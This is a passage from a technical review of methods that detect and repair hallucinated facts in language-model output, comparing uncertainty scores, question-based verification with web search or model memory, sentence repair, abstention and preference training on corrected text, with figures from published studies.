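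- SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence.
- Focus scores only keywords, corrects for how common each token is, and adds some of the doubt about earlier words that the model was attending to.

An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, gives these results for Llama3-8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false entity gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would give 0.5. The other columns use the threshold that gave each score its best F1.

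| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that were false | False entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Likelihood was barely better than guessing. It had to flag about 60% of all entities to catch 74% of the errors. CCP's best threshold flagged nearly everything. Focus flagged about a quarter of the entities and caught two-thirds of the errors. Part of its advantage would disappear in a sentence-by-sentence loop, because the list of concepts already leaves out most of the function words that Focus ignores.

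Focus is also hard to use in practice because it needs the model's attention scores, the internal weights that link each word to earlier ones. Faster, modern implementations of attention such as Flash-Attention don't make these scores available, so *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) excluded Focus from its tests.

The low scores warrant caution because none of the 17 models had written the biographies. The scores measured how improbable ChatGPT's words were under a different model, and ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more informative. Using a larger model from the same family, however, usually improved the result by less than 0.01.

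The labels support selecting concepts by type. About 36% of numbers were false, 34% of common nouns, 31% of proper nouns and 29% of adjectives, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. Among named entities, person names were false least often, at 13%, probably because the prompt had supplied the subject's name. EVER's extraction instructions fit this pattern well. But most numbers were right, and type is little help in telling which of two dates is wrong.

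Position mattered even more, with 9% of the first six words of a sentence being false, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. Using token probabilities to detect errors led to more false alarms at the start of a sentence and more missed errors towards the end. A plausible reason is that a sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words have to fit what the model has already written, including any mistake. A developer who uses token probabilities could compensate by checking more of the concepts near the end of a sentence.

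All five scores did poorly on biographies where less than 10% of the entities were false, with a best F1 of only about 0.2. This matters for current models, which make far fewer errors than ChatGPT did in 2023. If Focus kept the same rates of hits and false alarms on a text with only 2% false entities, it would flag about a fifth of all entities, and only one in fifteen of those flagged would be false. The flags would be useless as verdicts but still useful for choosing what to check, since checking only the flagged entities could catch two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the searches. The rates may differ for a newer model, because its remaining errors may be the ones it makes with confidence.

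### CLUE: comparing several answers

A developer who can't see token probabilities can ask the same question several times. If the model gives a different birth year each time, it probably doesn't know the year. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, apply this idea to separate concepts:

1. The model answers the prompt five times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. It lists the concepts in each answer, and the program pools them and merges those that mean almost the same.
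3. A smaller model compares every concept with every answer and estimates the probability that the answer entails the concept.
4. The program averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

If sᵢⱼ is the probability that answer i entails concept j, the uncertainty of the concept over N answers is

U(cⱼ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log sᵢⱼ

A concept that every answer clearly contains scores close to 0. One unlikely match can raise the score a lot. If the probabilities are 0.9 in four answers and 0.01 in the fifth, the score is about 1.0.

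CLUE's "concepts" are short descriptions that the model writes, so they are more like atomic claims than spans of the original sentence. When the question was who founded Apple, the three co-founders scored 0.004 and the founding year 0.175. The sale of Ronald Wayne's stake scored 7.965, because only one of the four answers printed in the paper mentioned it. Yet Wayne did sell his stake soon after the company began. CLUE measures how consistently the model mentions a fact, and a model may leave out a true detail because it isn't needed to answer the question.

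Wang, Bai and colleagues report AUROC values of 0.87 to 0.88 for CLUE on three sets of questions, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for using the smaller model directly. The test has the same weakness as the Apple example, because it labelled a concept as hallucinated if the reference answer did not entail it, even if it was true. The smaller model that produced these labels is also the one CLUE uses for its scores. In a separate test, CLUE's choice of the less relevant of two concepts matched the majority of human judges 91% of the time, compared with 58% for a method that scores whole sentences. However, the judges were assessing relevance to the question, not truth.

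CLUE would take a lot of computation in a loop that stops after every sentence, because the model would have to write several alternatives each time. The program would also have to match each description to words in the actual sentence before it could repair those words.

### Cheaper scores for long text

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many methods that use repeated answers to score uncertainty in long answers. One of the simplest did at least as well as the more complicated ones. It splits the original answer into claims and scores each claim by the average probability that the other answers entail it. The other answers stay whole, so their claims don't have to be extracted and matched. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which supports ranking concepts separately.

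Dentan and colleagues point out that using a language model to rewrite an answer as separate claims takes at least as much computation as generating the answer. Their own program instead splits the text using function words and punctuation, which takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate it. They tested token-based scores on 4,873 short answers, averaging about 25 tokens, from four small models in English, French, Spanish and German. They concluded that both accuracy and speed could still improve considerably.

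Token probabilities become less useful as the text gets longer, according to *IUQ* (2026). *IUQ* instead asks the model short questions about each claim and measures the uncertainty of the answers. A short answer can be worded in fewer ways, so its probabilities better reflect how certain the model is of the fact.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, found that the first token of a short answer may be enough. They take the 100 likeliest candidates for this token, calculate the entropy H of their probabilities and convert it to a confidence score:

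confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Its average AUROC was 0.820 across two sets of factual questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing the answer with ten further samples gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation for generation. The score's advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly equal. Asking the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 did worse, at 0.700. The result fits the "Joe Biden" example, where most of the uncertainty is also in the first token.

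Newer models don't necessarily make the older scores more reliable. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested several scores on Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models. When Gemma4-4B answered questions about news articles, the entropy of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. Zhu and colleagues propose a score based on the raw numbers a model computes before converting them to probabilities. They average it over the few tokens that look most doubtful, and can often compute it before the answer is complete. With Qwen3.5-4B on one set of general questions, this early score had an AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.793 for the full answer.

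The number of tokens that mattered depended on the subject. The news questions needed only one to five, while the questions about medical records needed 20 to 50. Most of the test answers were 10 to 45 tokens long, and Zhu and colleagues say tests on long-form text are still needed.

A sentence-by-sentence loop could use these findings with little extra computation, since the model already writes a question about each concept it checks. Before searching, the program could have the model answer an open version of the question, such as "When was Rick Mahler born?", and estimate its confidence from the first informative token. However, Gabriel and Wang tested only stand-alone questions, and they do not expect their score to catch false answers that the model gives with high confidence. To catch those, the program still has to look up concepts even when the model's confidence is high.

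## From a concept to a question and a verdict

To check a concept, the program first has to recover what the sentence claims about it, so it has the model write a question. Varshney and colleagues give the model the sentence, the topic of the article and the concept, and ask for a yes/no question that tests whether the concept is correct. Kang and colleagues forbid pronouns and require the question to contain the concept. GPT-3.5 gets only these instructions, while smaller models also get three worked examples. In one example, the concept "more than 600 works" becomes "Did Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart compose more than 600 works during his lifetime?" The word "his" breaks the rule against pronouns, but the meaning is still clear because the question names Mozart.

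The question has to make sense on its own because the later steps don't use the original sentence. The search engine receives only the question, and the model then answers it from a prompt containing the question and the search results.

### Yes/no or open questions

An open question asks for the fact instead of stating it. Varshney and colleagues show both kinds for a sentence about the physician John Russell Reynolds:

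| Concept | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| London | Was John Russell Reynolds born in London? | Where was John Russell Reynolds born? |
| 1820 | Was John Russell Reynolds born in 1820? | What year was John Russell Reynolds born? |
| University of London | Did Reynolds study medicine at the University of London? | What university did John Russell Reynolds study medicine at? |

Yes/no questions are preferred because their answers are easier to check. After an open question, the program still has to decide whether "Austin" matches "Austin, Texas" or "doctor" matches "physician", which usually takes another model call.

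A yes/no question contains the claim, and the model may answer yes even when the claim is false. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from ChatGPT. When asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, ChatGPT gave the correct date, 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. It also correctly gave Washington, D.C., as John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace, but when the question suggested Boston, it answered yes and then named the Washington hospital where he was born.

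They also tested open and yes/no questions on 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films. The model, Llama 65B, wrote a list, questioned its own entries without any search, and then wrote a corrected list. Only 12% of the entries in the original lists were right. When the model answered each question in a separate prompt without the original list, open questions raised this to 22% and yes/no questions to 19%. When the model could see the list while answering, both kinds gave 15%. Hiding the earlier answer therefore made at least as much difference as the form of the question, and the gap of three percentage points between open and yes/no questions is small for a test on 55 lists.

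Newer models don't necessarily lean towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reworded questions with two neutral options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", as yes/no questions. In English, all five models, including GPT-4o, then chose the negative answer 31% to 203% more often. Four still leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, which reverses the meaning of "no". Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and all the texts were legal documents. In a fact-checking loop, a lean towards "yes" would let errors through and a lean towards "no" would cause false alarms, so a developer would have to measure the lean for the particular model and language.

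Open questions can mislead too. "What university did John Russell Reynolds study medicine at?" assumes that he studied medicine, and a model may answer as if he did even if he didn't. Varshney and colleagues collected 50 questions with false assumptions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, such as why golf balls are bigger than basketballs. With search results in the prompt, it still answered 76% of them wrongly. Open questions also work poorly when there are several right answers. The answer to "What did he do after college?" may be true but not mention the job in the sentence being checked.

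For a date or a birthplace, an open question seems safer if the model answers from memory. It is less clear which form is better when the model has search results to read, because neither Dhuliawala and colleagues nor Braun compared the two in that setting.

### Evidence, reasoning and a label

Varshney and colleagues search the web with Bing and put the results in front of the question. The model must then answer "Yes" or "No" based on that text. It has no good answer when the results don't mention the fact, so a "No" can mean either that the results contradict the sentence or that they don't address it.

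Kang and colleagues, who search for evidence with Google, separate these cases with three labels. "True" means that the evidence supports the concept, "False" that it contradicts it, and "Not Enough Information" (NEI) that it does neither. The label determines the repair, since EVER corrects a contradicted detail but rewrites the whole sentence if a fact merely lacks support.

The model has to give its reasoning before the label. Since it writes one token at a time, the label can then depend on the reasoning, whereas an explanation written afterwards could only justify a choice already made. The prompt includes three worked examples:

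- "Was Jane Austen an English novelist?" The evidence calls her one, so the label is True.
- "Is Ada Lovelace regarded as the first computer programmer?" The evidence mentions her work on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine but not this reputation, so the label is NEI.
- "Was Leonardo da Vinci a 17th-century composer known for his operas?" The evidence gives his dates as 1452 to 1519, so the label is False.

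Many books do call Lovelace the first programmer, so a different search result would have changed the verdict. In the Leonardo example, the model's reasoning relies on "the known facts" even though the dates alone would have settled the question. That is a bad habit to demonstrate in a prompt meant to keep the model to the evidence.

A single search may miss the relevant page, so Fan and colleagues use a model to plan the searches for the HalluHard benchmark. The model writes a query, receives five sources, checks whether they are enough to judge the claim, and searches again if they aren't. GPT-5-mini-thinking then gives the verdict. The searches for ten responses cost about $0.11. The whole procedure cost about a third as much as OpenAI's own web search agent and took roughly as long.

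### Memory or web search

Instead of searching, the program can have the model answer from memory, which Kang and colleagues call self-query. A model can correct its own mistakes this way because it often answers a short question more accurately than it writes a long text. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in Boston, about 17% of the names were right. When they asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a correct answer often just shows that the name doesn't belong on the list. In one example, the model listed Hillary Clinton as born in New York but, when asked directly, gave her birthplace as Chicago.

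Kang and colleagues start the model's answer with "According to Wikipedia" to help it recall what it has memorized. The model has no access to Wikipedia at that point. In one faulty worked example, they label the question about Ada Lovelace NEI because Wikipedia doesn't mention her "high school love", which has nothing to do with programming.

Varshney and colleagues compared self-query with web search on their hand-labelled articles, checking every concept. They flagged a sentence if at least one of its concepts failed the check.

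| | Self-query | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| False concepts flagged (recall) | 46% | 88% |
| Flagged concepts that were false (precision) | 48% | 58% |
| True concepts passed | 75% | 68% |
| False sentences flagged (recall) | 64% | 86% |
| Flagged sentences that were false (precision) | 60% | 62% |
| True sentences passed | 61% | 52% |

These figures imply that about a third of all concepts were false. Out of 100 concepts, self-query would flag 32, of which 15 would be false. Picking 32 at random would catch about 11 false ones, so the model's memory added little. Web search would flag 50, catching 29 of the 33 false concepts but raising 21 false alarms.

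Web search was therefore much better at catching errors, but it also rejected more true concepts than self-query did. Varshney and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that the model must answer yes or no, so it may answer "No" when the search results don't mention a fact. The researchers accept these false alarms because their repair step rarely damages a true sentence.

Search also did better than self-query in EVER. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-query raised the average FActScore of biographies from 71.8% to 75.2%, while search raised it to 94.5%. These scores were measured after repair, which also uses the search results, so better detection explains only part of the difference.

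### How false alarms add up

A sentence passes only if all its concepts pass. With web search, 68.3% of true concepts passed, and the average sentence had 3.27 concepts. If the checks were independent, the share of true sentences that pass would be

0.683^3.27 ≈ 0.29

The actual share was 52%. Part of the gap comes from using an average number of concepts per sentence. Some sentences have one concept and others six, and those with few concepts raise the overall pass rate by more than those with many lower it. Allowing for this spread brings the prediction to about 34%.

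True sentences probably also contain fewer concepts than false ones, because each added fact is another chance to make a mistake. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each true concept still had a 68.3% chance of passing, true sentences would have to average about 1.7 concepts and false ones about five.

The most plausible explanation for the rest is that concepts in the same sentence tend to pass or fail together. A full biography may confirm the date, the place and the job, but if the web has little on the person, all three may fail. True concepts in false sentences may also fail unusually often, which would lower the 68.3% without affecting any true sentence. This could happen when a question about a true concept repeats a false one. If Reynolds had studied medicine somewhere else, "Did Reynolds study medicine at the University of London?" would get a "No" even when the concept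 being tested was "medicine".

The missed errors fit this explanation. Sentences had about one false concept each overall, but all the false concepts were in the 47.5% of sentences that were false, so a false sentence had about 2.3 on average. With that many chances per sentence, independent checks should have flagged well over 88% of the false sentences, but web search flagged only 86%. Some of the missed sentences may also have been wrong in a way that no listed concept captured.

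These false alarm rates would be a serious problem for a current model, which makes fewer errors. If only 5% of concepts were false and the checks were no better than in 2023, about one flag in eight would mark a false concept. Independent checks would have to accept about 97% of true concepts for nine out of ten true sentences of average length to pass.

### When the evidence settles nothing

The NEI label makes it possible to look at unsupported concepts separately. The 300 concepts from biographies that Kang and colleagues examined, mentioned earlier, all had this label. They fell into four groups:

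| What they found | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence did not mention the fact | 65% | Whether Jorge Enríquez's success in Liga MX, Mexico's top football league, earned him a debut for the national team |
| The evidence was relevant, but a verdict needed further inference | 15% | Whether the boxer Chris John was one of the most dominant featherweight champions ever, when the evidence gave only his ranking |
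| The question was a matter of opinion | 9% | Whether a footballer had left a lasting impact on the sport |
| The label was wrong, because the evidence did support or contradict the concept | 11% | |

Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the NEI labels are accurate, which seems fair for 89% of the sample. But they examined only NEI labels, so their analysis doesn't show how often the model chose True or False without enough evidence, or how many of the 300 concepts were false.

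Some NEI labels result from the way the model wrote the question. The question about Enríquez combines a simple fact, that he played for Mexico, with a claim about why he was selected. The evidence mentioned his first appearance for the national team, so a question about that alone might have passed. The categories also overlap, because whether a boxer was among the most dominant champions is at least partly a matter of opinion.

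Other NEI labels depend on which source the program uses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a test in which the same program checked claims from biographies twice, once against web search results and once against the person's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the search results had supported.

A checker may also treat missing evidence as proof of an error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports a test with legal citations, including real ones missing from CourtListener, a free online database of American court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these real citations as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through other sources, such as a wider web search, and left 33 undecided. Searching longer helps, but in 36.7% of the cases where GPT-5 missed an error, it had used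 up its 30 permitted steps before it checked the citation. It also often repeated searches, and sometimes became less sure of a match it had already found.

### Wrong pages and wrong people

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that EVER requires only a reference that supports the fact, and that this reference may be wrong. Unlike a human fact-checker, the program doesn't check who made a claim or when. It would therefore probably label a mistake True if several pages had copied it.

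Sources can also disagree. EVER's prompt lists several pieces of evidence one after another but gives no rule for conflicts, so the model has to choose which to use. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the people who audited automatic verdicts had a rule to mark conflicting evidence as "Cannot tell", which corresponds to NEI. A developer could add the same rule to the prompt, though this would leave more concepts undecided.

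Those auditors also treated evidence about a different person with the same name as neither supporting nor contradicting a claim. This rule is easy for a person to apply but harder for a program that receives short search snippets. The question could include an identifying detail, such as "the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler", but that detail may itself be wrong. Names that are merely similar can also cause errors. When GPT-3.5 replaced Harry S. Kennedy with John F. Kennedy in the earlier example, Varshney and colleagues blamed the repair step's dependence on the search results.

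Jia and colleagues address a related problem, in which a false name or number seems supported because the same words happen to occur in the retrieved text. Their system scores how well the name or number matches that text. It scores the match again after removing the strongest passage, and again after removing capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. If the score drops sharply, the system treats the support as unreliable. This should reduce accidental matches, but a true fact that appears on only one page would also look unreliable.

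### A model that judges its own claims

In both 2023 methods, the model that wrote the sentence also writes the question and gives the verdict. This is convenient, but a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it in a self-query. With search results, the model can detect the mistake if it bases its verdict on them rather than on its memory.

Even current models don't always keep to the text they are given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). The older GPT-4.1 had a rate of 5.6%. Judging one fact is easier than writing a summary, but the model also generates the reasoning before a support label, and it can add something there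 that the evidence doesn't contain.

The program can reduce this risk by keeping the original sentence out of the prompt, as both 2023 methods do, though a yes/no question still reveals the claim. It can also ask more than one model. In *CAAFC* (2026), the models' unanimous verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the majority of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.946, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The models were probably unanimous on the easier cases, so this is little evidence that their other verdicts are reliable. A program could accept unanimous verdicts and search further only when the models disagree.

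### How accurately current systems check a fact

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports the most informative recent test of checking with web search, an audit of VeriScore, which judges each claim from ten search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. About a third of its rejections were therefore false alarms, a weakness it shares with Varshney and colleagues' 2023 check. The researchers used only the evidence they were shown, so the audit measures how well VeriScore judges claims against search results, not whether the claims are true.

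Three smaller validations also compared automatic verdicts with human ones. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people with web access checked the labels OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave to claims in biographies. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), three people judged whether cited sources supported the claims in 30 examples. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three models' verdicts on claims with those of two annotators.

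| Test | Claims or examples | Humans agreed with each other | Automatic verdict agreed with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | 300 | 78% | 84% |
| *Truth in Contrast*, English | 109 | 88% | 76% |
| *Truth in Contrast*, German | 71 | 89% | 86% |
| *Truth in Contrast*, Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83% |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | 30 | 78% | 93% |

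In the first row, the automatic verdict could agree with the two human annotators more often than they agreed with each other because the comparison used only claims that both had labeled the same way. The annotators for *Truth in Contrast* worked from English translations of the German and Hindi claims.

The best results come from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*. One annotator judged 101 claims and found 46 unsupported. Gemini-3 Flash caught all 46 and GPT-5.2 caught 45, with false alarms on only 3 to 5 of the 55 supported claims. At those false-alarm rates, 73% to 83% of true sentences with 3.27 concepts would pass if the checks were independent, compared with 29% at the 2023 rate. However, Gemini-3 Flash had rejected about half of the claims in the sample. If it rejects far fewer in ordinary text, the sample understates the rate of missed errors and overstates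 the rate of false alarms.

The other annotator was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 applying their rule against overstatement more strictly in borderline cases. A strict standard may also explain some of the false alarms in the test of whole sentences described earlier, where GPT-5.1 flagged a third of the supported sentences. A developer can reduce these by telling the model how much paraphrase or rounding to accept, but some disagreement will remain. Even two people who had worked through the same instructions together agreed on only 87.8% of 49 claims.

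## What is done with a sentence that fails

When a concept fails its check, the program can have the model correct the wrong detail or rewrite the whole sentence. It can also keep the sentence and add a warning, or withhold the answer.

Varshney and colleagues use the same repair prompt for every failure, whether the evidence contradicts the sentence or merely fails to support it.

In EVER, Kang and colleagues follow each repair with a second check:

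1. The model corrects a contradicted detail, or rewrites the whole sentence if a fact lacks support. For a rewrite, it also receives a note about which fact that was.
2. The program checks the new sentence in the same way. If it still contradicts the evidence, the model corrects it again.
3. If a fact still lacks support, the response depends on the task. In a long text, the program keeps the sentence and marks it "not sure". For a short question, it declines to answer unless it has found another answer that the evidence supports.

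Evidence that contradicts a claim usually supplies the correct fact to replace it. If the evidence doesn't mention the claim, the model has no replacement, so it has to drop the claim or write about something else.

Checking a repaired sentence is useful because the repair often adds facts. In one of Varshney and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had written that Rick Mahler was born in San Diego in 1956. The repaired sentence said he was born in Austin on 5 August 1953, which added a day and month. Their program adds repaired sentences to the article without checking them.

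### What the model sees when it resumes

The repaired sentence replaces the old one in the prompt, so the prompt contains no sign of the mistake. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the program could also add the search results to the prompt for the model to use in its next sentence.

The correction can also stay visible in the text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to respond when a probe flags something it has written. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the statement, and writes a short response. The program inserts the best of 32 such responses into the text the model is continuing.

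This reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 percentage points to having the responses in the text when the model resumed writing, 13 to the responses resolving the flagged errors, and 10 to the trained model making fewer errors initially. A visible correction may also serve as an example that leads the model to make fewer errors later. A program that silently replaces the sentence would lose that effect, so the 35 points may overstate what the 2023 methods gain from continuing with repaired text.

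### How often repair works

Varshney and colleagues tested their repair prompt on sentences that the web search check had flagged, including true sentences flagged by mistake. Out of every 100 flagged sentences, the results were:

| Before repair | After repair | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | 41 |
| False | False | 30 |
| True | True | 28 |
| True | False | 1 |

The repair made 57.6% of the false sentences true and 3.06% of the true ones false. Since the check caught 86% of false sentences, detection and repair together would fix about half of them.

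The check flagged 48% of true sentences, but the repair so rarely damaged them that these false alarms were acceptable for GPT-3.5, which got nearly half of its sentences wrong. Still, the repair would make about 1.5% of all true sentences false. If fewer than about 3% of the original sentences were false, the program would create more false sentences than it removed. A current model would probably check and repair more accurately, but it also starts with far fewer errors.

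The successful repairs range from a changed detail to a new sentence. For example, GPT-3.5 had written that William J. Flanagan Jr. founded a financial services firm in New York. The new sentence correctly described him as a retired four-star admiral.

In many of the failures, the repair fixed one error and left another. In an article about Matthew Aylmer, a naval officer, the repair changed the year he joined the Royal Navy from 1790 to 1678 but kept the claim that he served in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, which began more than a century later. One possible cause is that the program stops checking at the first failed concept, so the search results may not cover the others.

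A repair can also replace one error with another. GPT-3.5 had written that the racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began his career in 1951. The repair correctly changed his birth to Grimsby in 1909, but it dated the start of his career to his 1935 win in the Junior Manx Grand Prix, when he had been racing since 1930. The model seems to have taken a real date from the evidence and attached the wrong claim to it.

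The repair that turned Harry S. Kennedy into John F. Kennedy is harder to catch, because every fact in the new sentence is true of John F. Kennedy and would pass a check. The model would then continue the article about Harry S. Kennedy from a sentence about John F. Kennedy. A program could prevent this by testing whether the repaired sentence is still about the original subject.

Repeating the repair barely changed accuracy in EVER. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and web search, the average FActScore of the biographies was 94.5% after one round, 94.7% after two, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four. The share of exact answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning stayed between 42.3% and 43.5%. Kang and colleagues conclude that one round is generally enough, but they tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a weaker model might leave more errors for a second round to fix.

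### Declining to answer

Kang and colleagues tested abstention on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered using passages from a Google search. They compared EVER with the same model without checks, and with a version whose prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Their accuracy and abstention rates imply these results per 100 questions:

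| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 79.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Search, with an instruction to decline | 73.2 | 16.8 | 10.0 |
| EVER | 81.5 | 14.5 | 4.0 |

The instruction to decline prevented some wrong answers but also some right ones. EVER prevented more of the wrong answers and lost fewer of the right ones, probably because it tries to repair an answer before abandoning it.

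Kang and colleagues also report the share of "trustworthy" responses, which counts both right answers and refusals. They give 87.7% for EVER and 82.0% for the model with the instruction, but their formula gives 85.5% and 83.2%, so EVER's lead should be about two percentage points, not nearly six. The measure is easy to exploit, since a model that declined every question would score 100%.

For long texts, EVER marks a doubtful sentence "not sure" instead of abstaining. The mark warns the reader but leaves the claim in place, and the model may build on it in the next sentence. Leaving out such claims would avoid this, but it would also remove some true statements that the search failed to confirm.

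### The choice of repairing model

In both 2023 methods, the model that wrote a sentence also rewrites it if it fails. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, tested other combinations with their system, Streaming-VR. A small model trained for the task judges whether each sentence is true or false, and a second model rewrites the false ones. The rewriting model gets no evidence beyond what the original model had.

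One of their tests used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers. The score measures how well another model can extract the right answer to each interpretation from the text. Ko and colleagues first had a model write each complete answer, then processed it sentence by sentence. The results therefore show the effect of the repairs alone, without any benefit to later sentences. In every row of this table, Mistral 7B did the checking:

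| Writing model | Repairing model | Score without passages, before and after | Score with five passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 20.7 → 29.6 | 31.2 → 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 23.7 → 29.4 | 31.7 → 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 → 24.3 | 31.7 → 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | 23.7 → 23.7 | 31.7 → 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.8 → 29.4 | 35.0 → 33.9 |

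The two small models improved considerably when a stronger model repaired their answers. Llama gained almost nothing from repairing its own answers, and when it also did the checking, its score fell slightly, to 23.3 without passages and 31.1 with them. When GPT-4o did the repairs, using Llama instead of Mistral as the checker made little difference.

GPT-4o's repairs made its own answers worse. Ko and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, in which the model changes a sentence that was already good. Errors by the checking model probably contributed too. Its false training examples were true sentences to which GPT-4o had deliberately added an error. It judged 87% of similar test sentences correctly, but GPT-4o's real mistakes may look different. When the checking model flags a true sentence, GPT-4o has to rewrite it with no new information.

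New evidence seems to matter more than which model does the repair. In EVER, GPT-3.5 also repairs its own sentences, and its FActScore rose far more when it used search results than when it relied on memory. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a model can repair its own sentences if it has new evidence.

Repairing sentences that are already written can also make an answer repetitive. When asked whom Sam marries in the television series *Foyle's War*, Llama gave a confused answer with several false sentences. After GPT-4o repaired them, the answer stated twice that she marries Adam Wainwright, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker. A model that wrote each sentence after the previous one had been repaired would be less likely to repeat the fact.

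### Training on repaired text

The loop produces pairs of texts on the same subject, one repaired and one not. Kang and colleagues use such pairs to train a model to make fewer errors even when its writing isn't checked. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to write the repaired text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

For a prompt x, let y₁ be the repaired text and y₂ the unrepaired one. The model in training gives a text the probability π(y | x), and a frozen copy of the original model gives it π₀(y | x). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

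L = −E[log σ(α log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − α log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))]

E is the average over all pairs, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how much a change in probability affects the loss. At the start, both models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the repaired text and halves that of the unrepaired text, the loss falls to about 0.63 with α = 0.1.

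Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 pairs of biographies. They set each preferred biography against 20 ordinary ones about the same person. They compared several kinds of preferred text:

| Preferred text | FActScore after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.8% |
| The higher-scoring of two ordinary biographies (a method called FactTune) | 45.4% |
| Repaired from the model's memory | 47.3% |
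| Written with retrieved passages, not repaired | 50.2% |
| Repaired with search results | 52.8% |
| Written with retrieved passages and repaired with search results | 53.9% |

Training on repaired text worked best, but it beat the closest alternative by only two to four percentage points. It also didn't replace the checks. Llama 2 7B scored 76.9% when it ran the full loop with web search, and training on the repaired texts achieved about 40% of the gain from that loop.

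If the training biographies covered the same people as the test, the model could have memorized the corrected facts. The test used 183 people. Kang and colleagues don't name the people in the training set, but it has 10,000 pairs at 20 per person, or about 500 people. FActScore has a separate list of 500 names without human labels, so they probably used that, in which case nobody in the test was also in the training set.

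A later test with separate subjects found a smaller gain. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, repeated EVER's training method using 400 people for training and 100 others for testing. The FActScore of Llama 2 7B rose from 38.6% to 42.7%, compared with 46.6% for FactTune. Xie and colleagues also used the untrained Llama model to judge the claims and a different procedure to calculate the scores, which could explain the smaller gain even if the original test had no overlap between training and test subjects.

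They argue that rewarding a model for stating a corrected fact may encourage guessing if the fact is obscure and the model barely learned it in its original training. They therefore ask the model, without giving it evidence, whether each false claim is factual. If it answers "unknown", they remove the claim instead of correcting it. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the FActScore from 51.0% to 65.4%, while correcting every false claim raised it to 64.4%. A difference of one point on 100 test subjects is weak evidence for their argument. The objection also applies only to training, since a correction during writing doesn't change the model.

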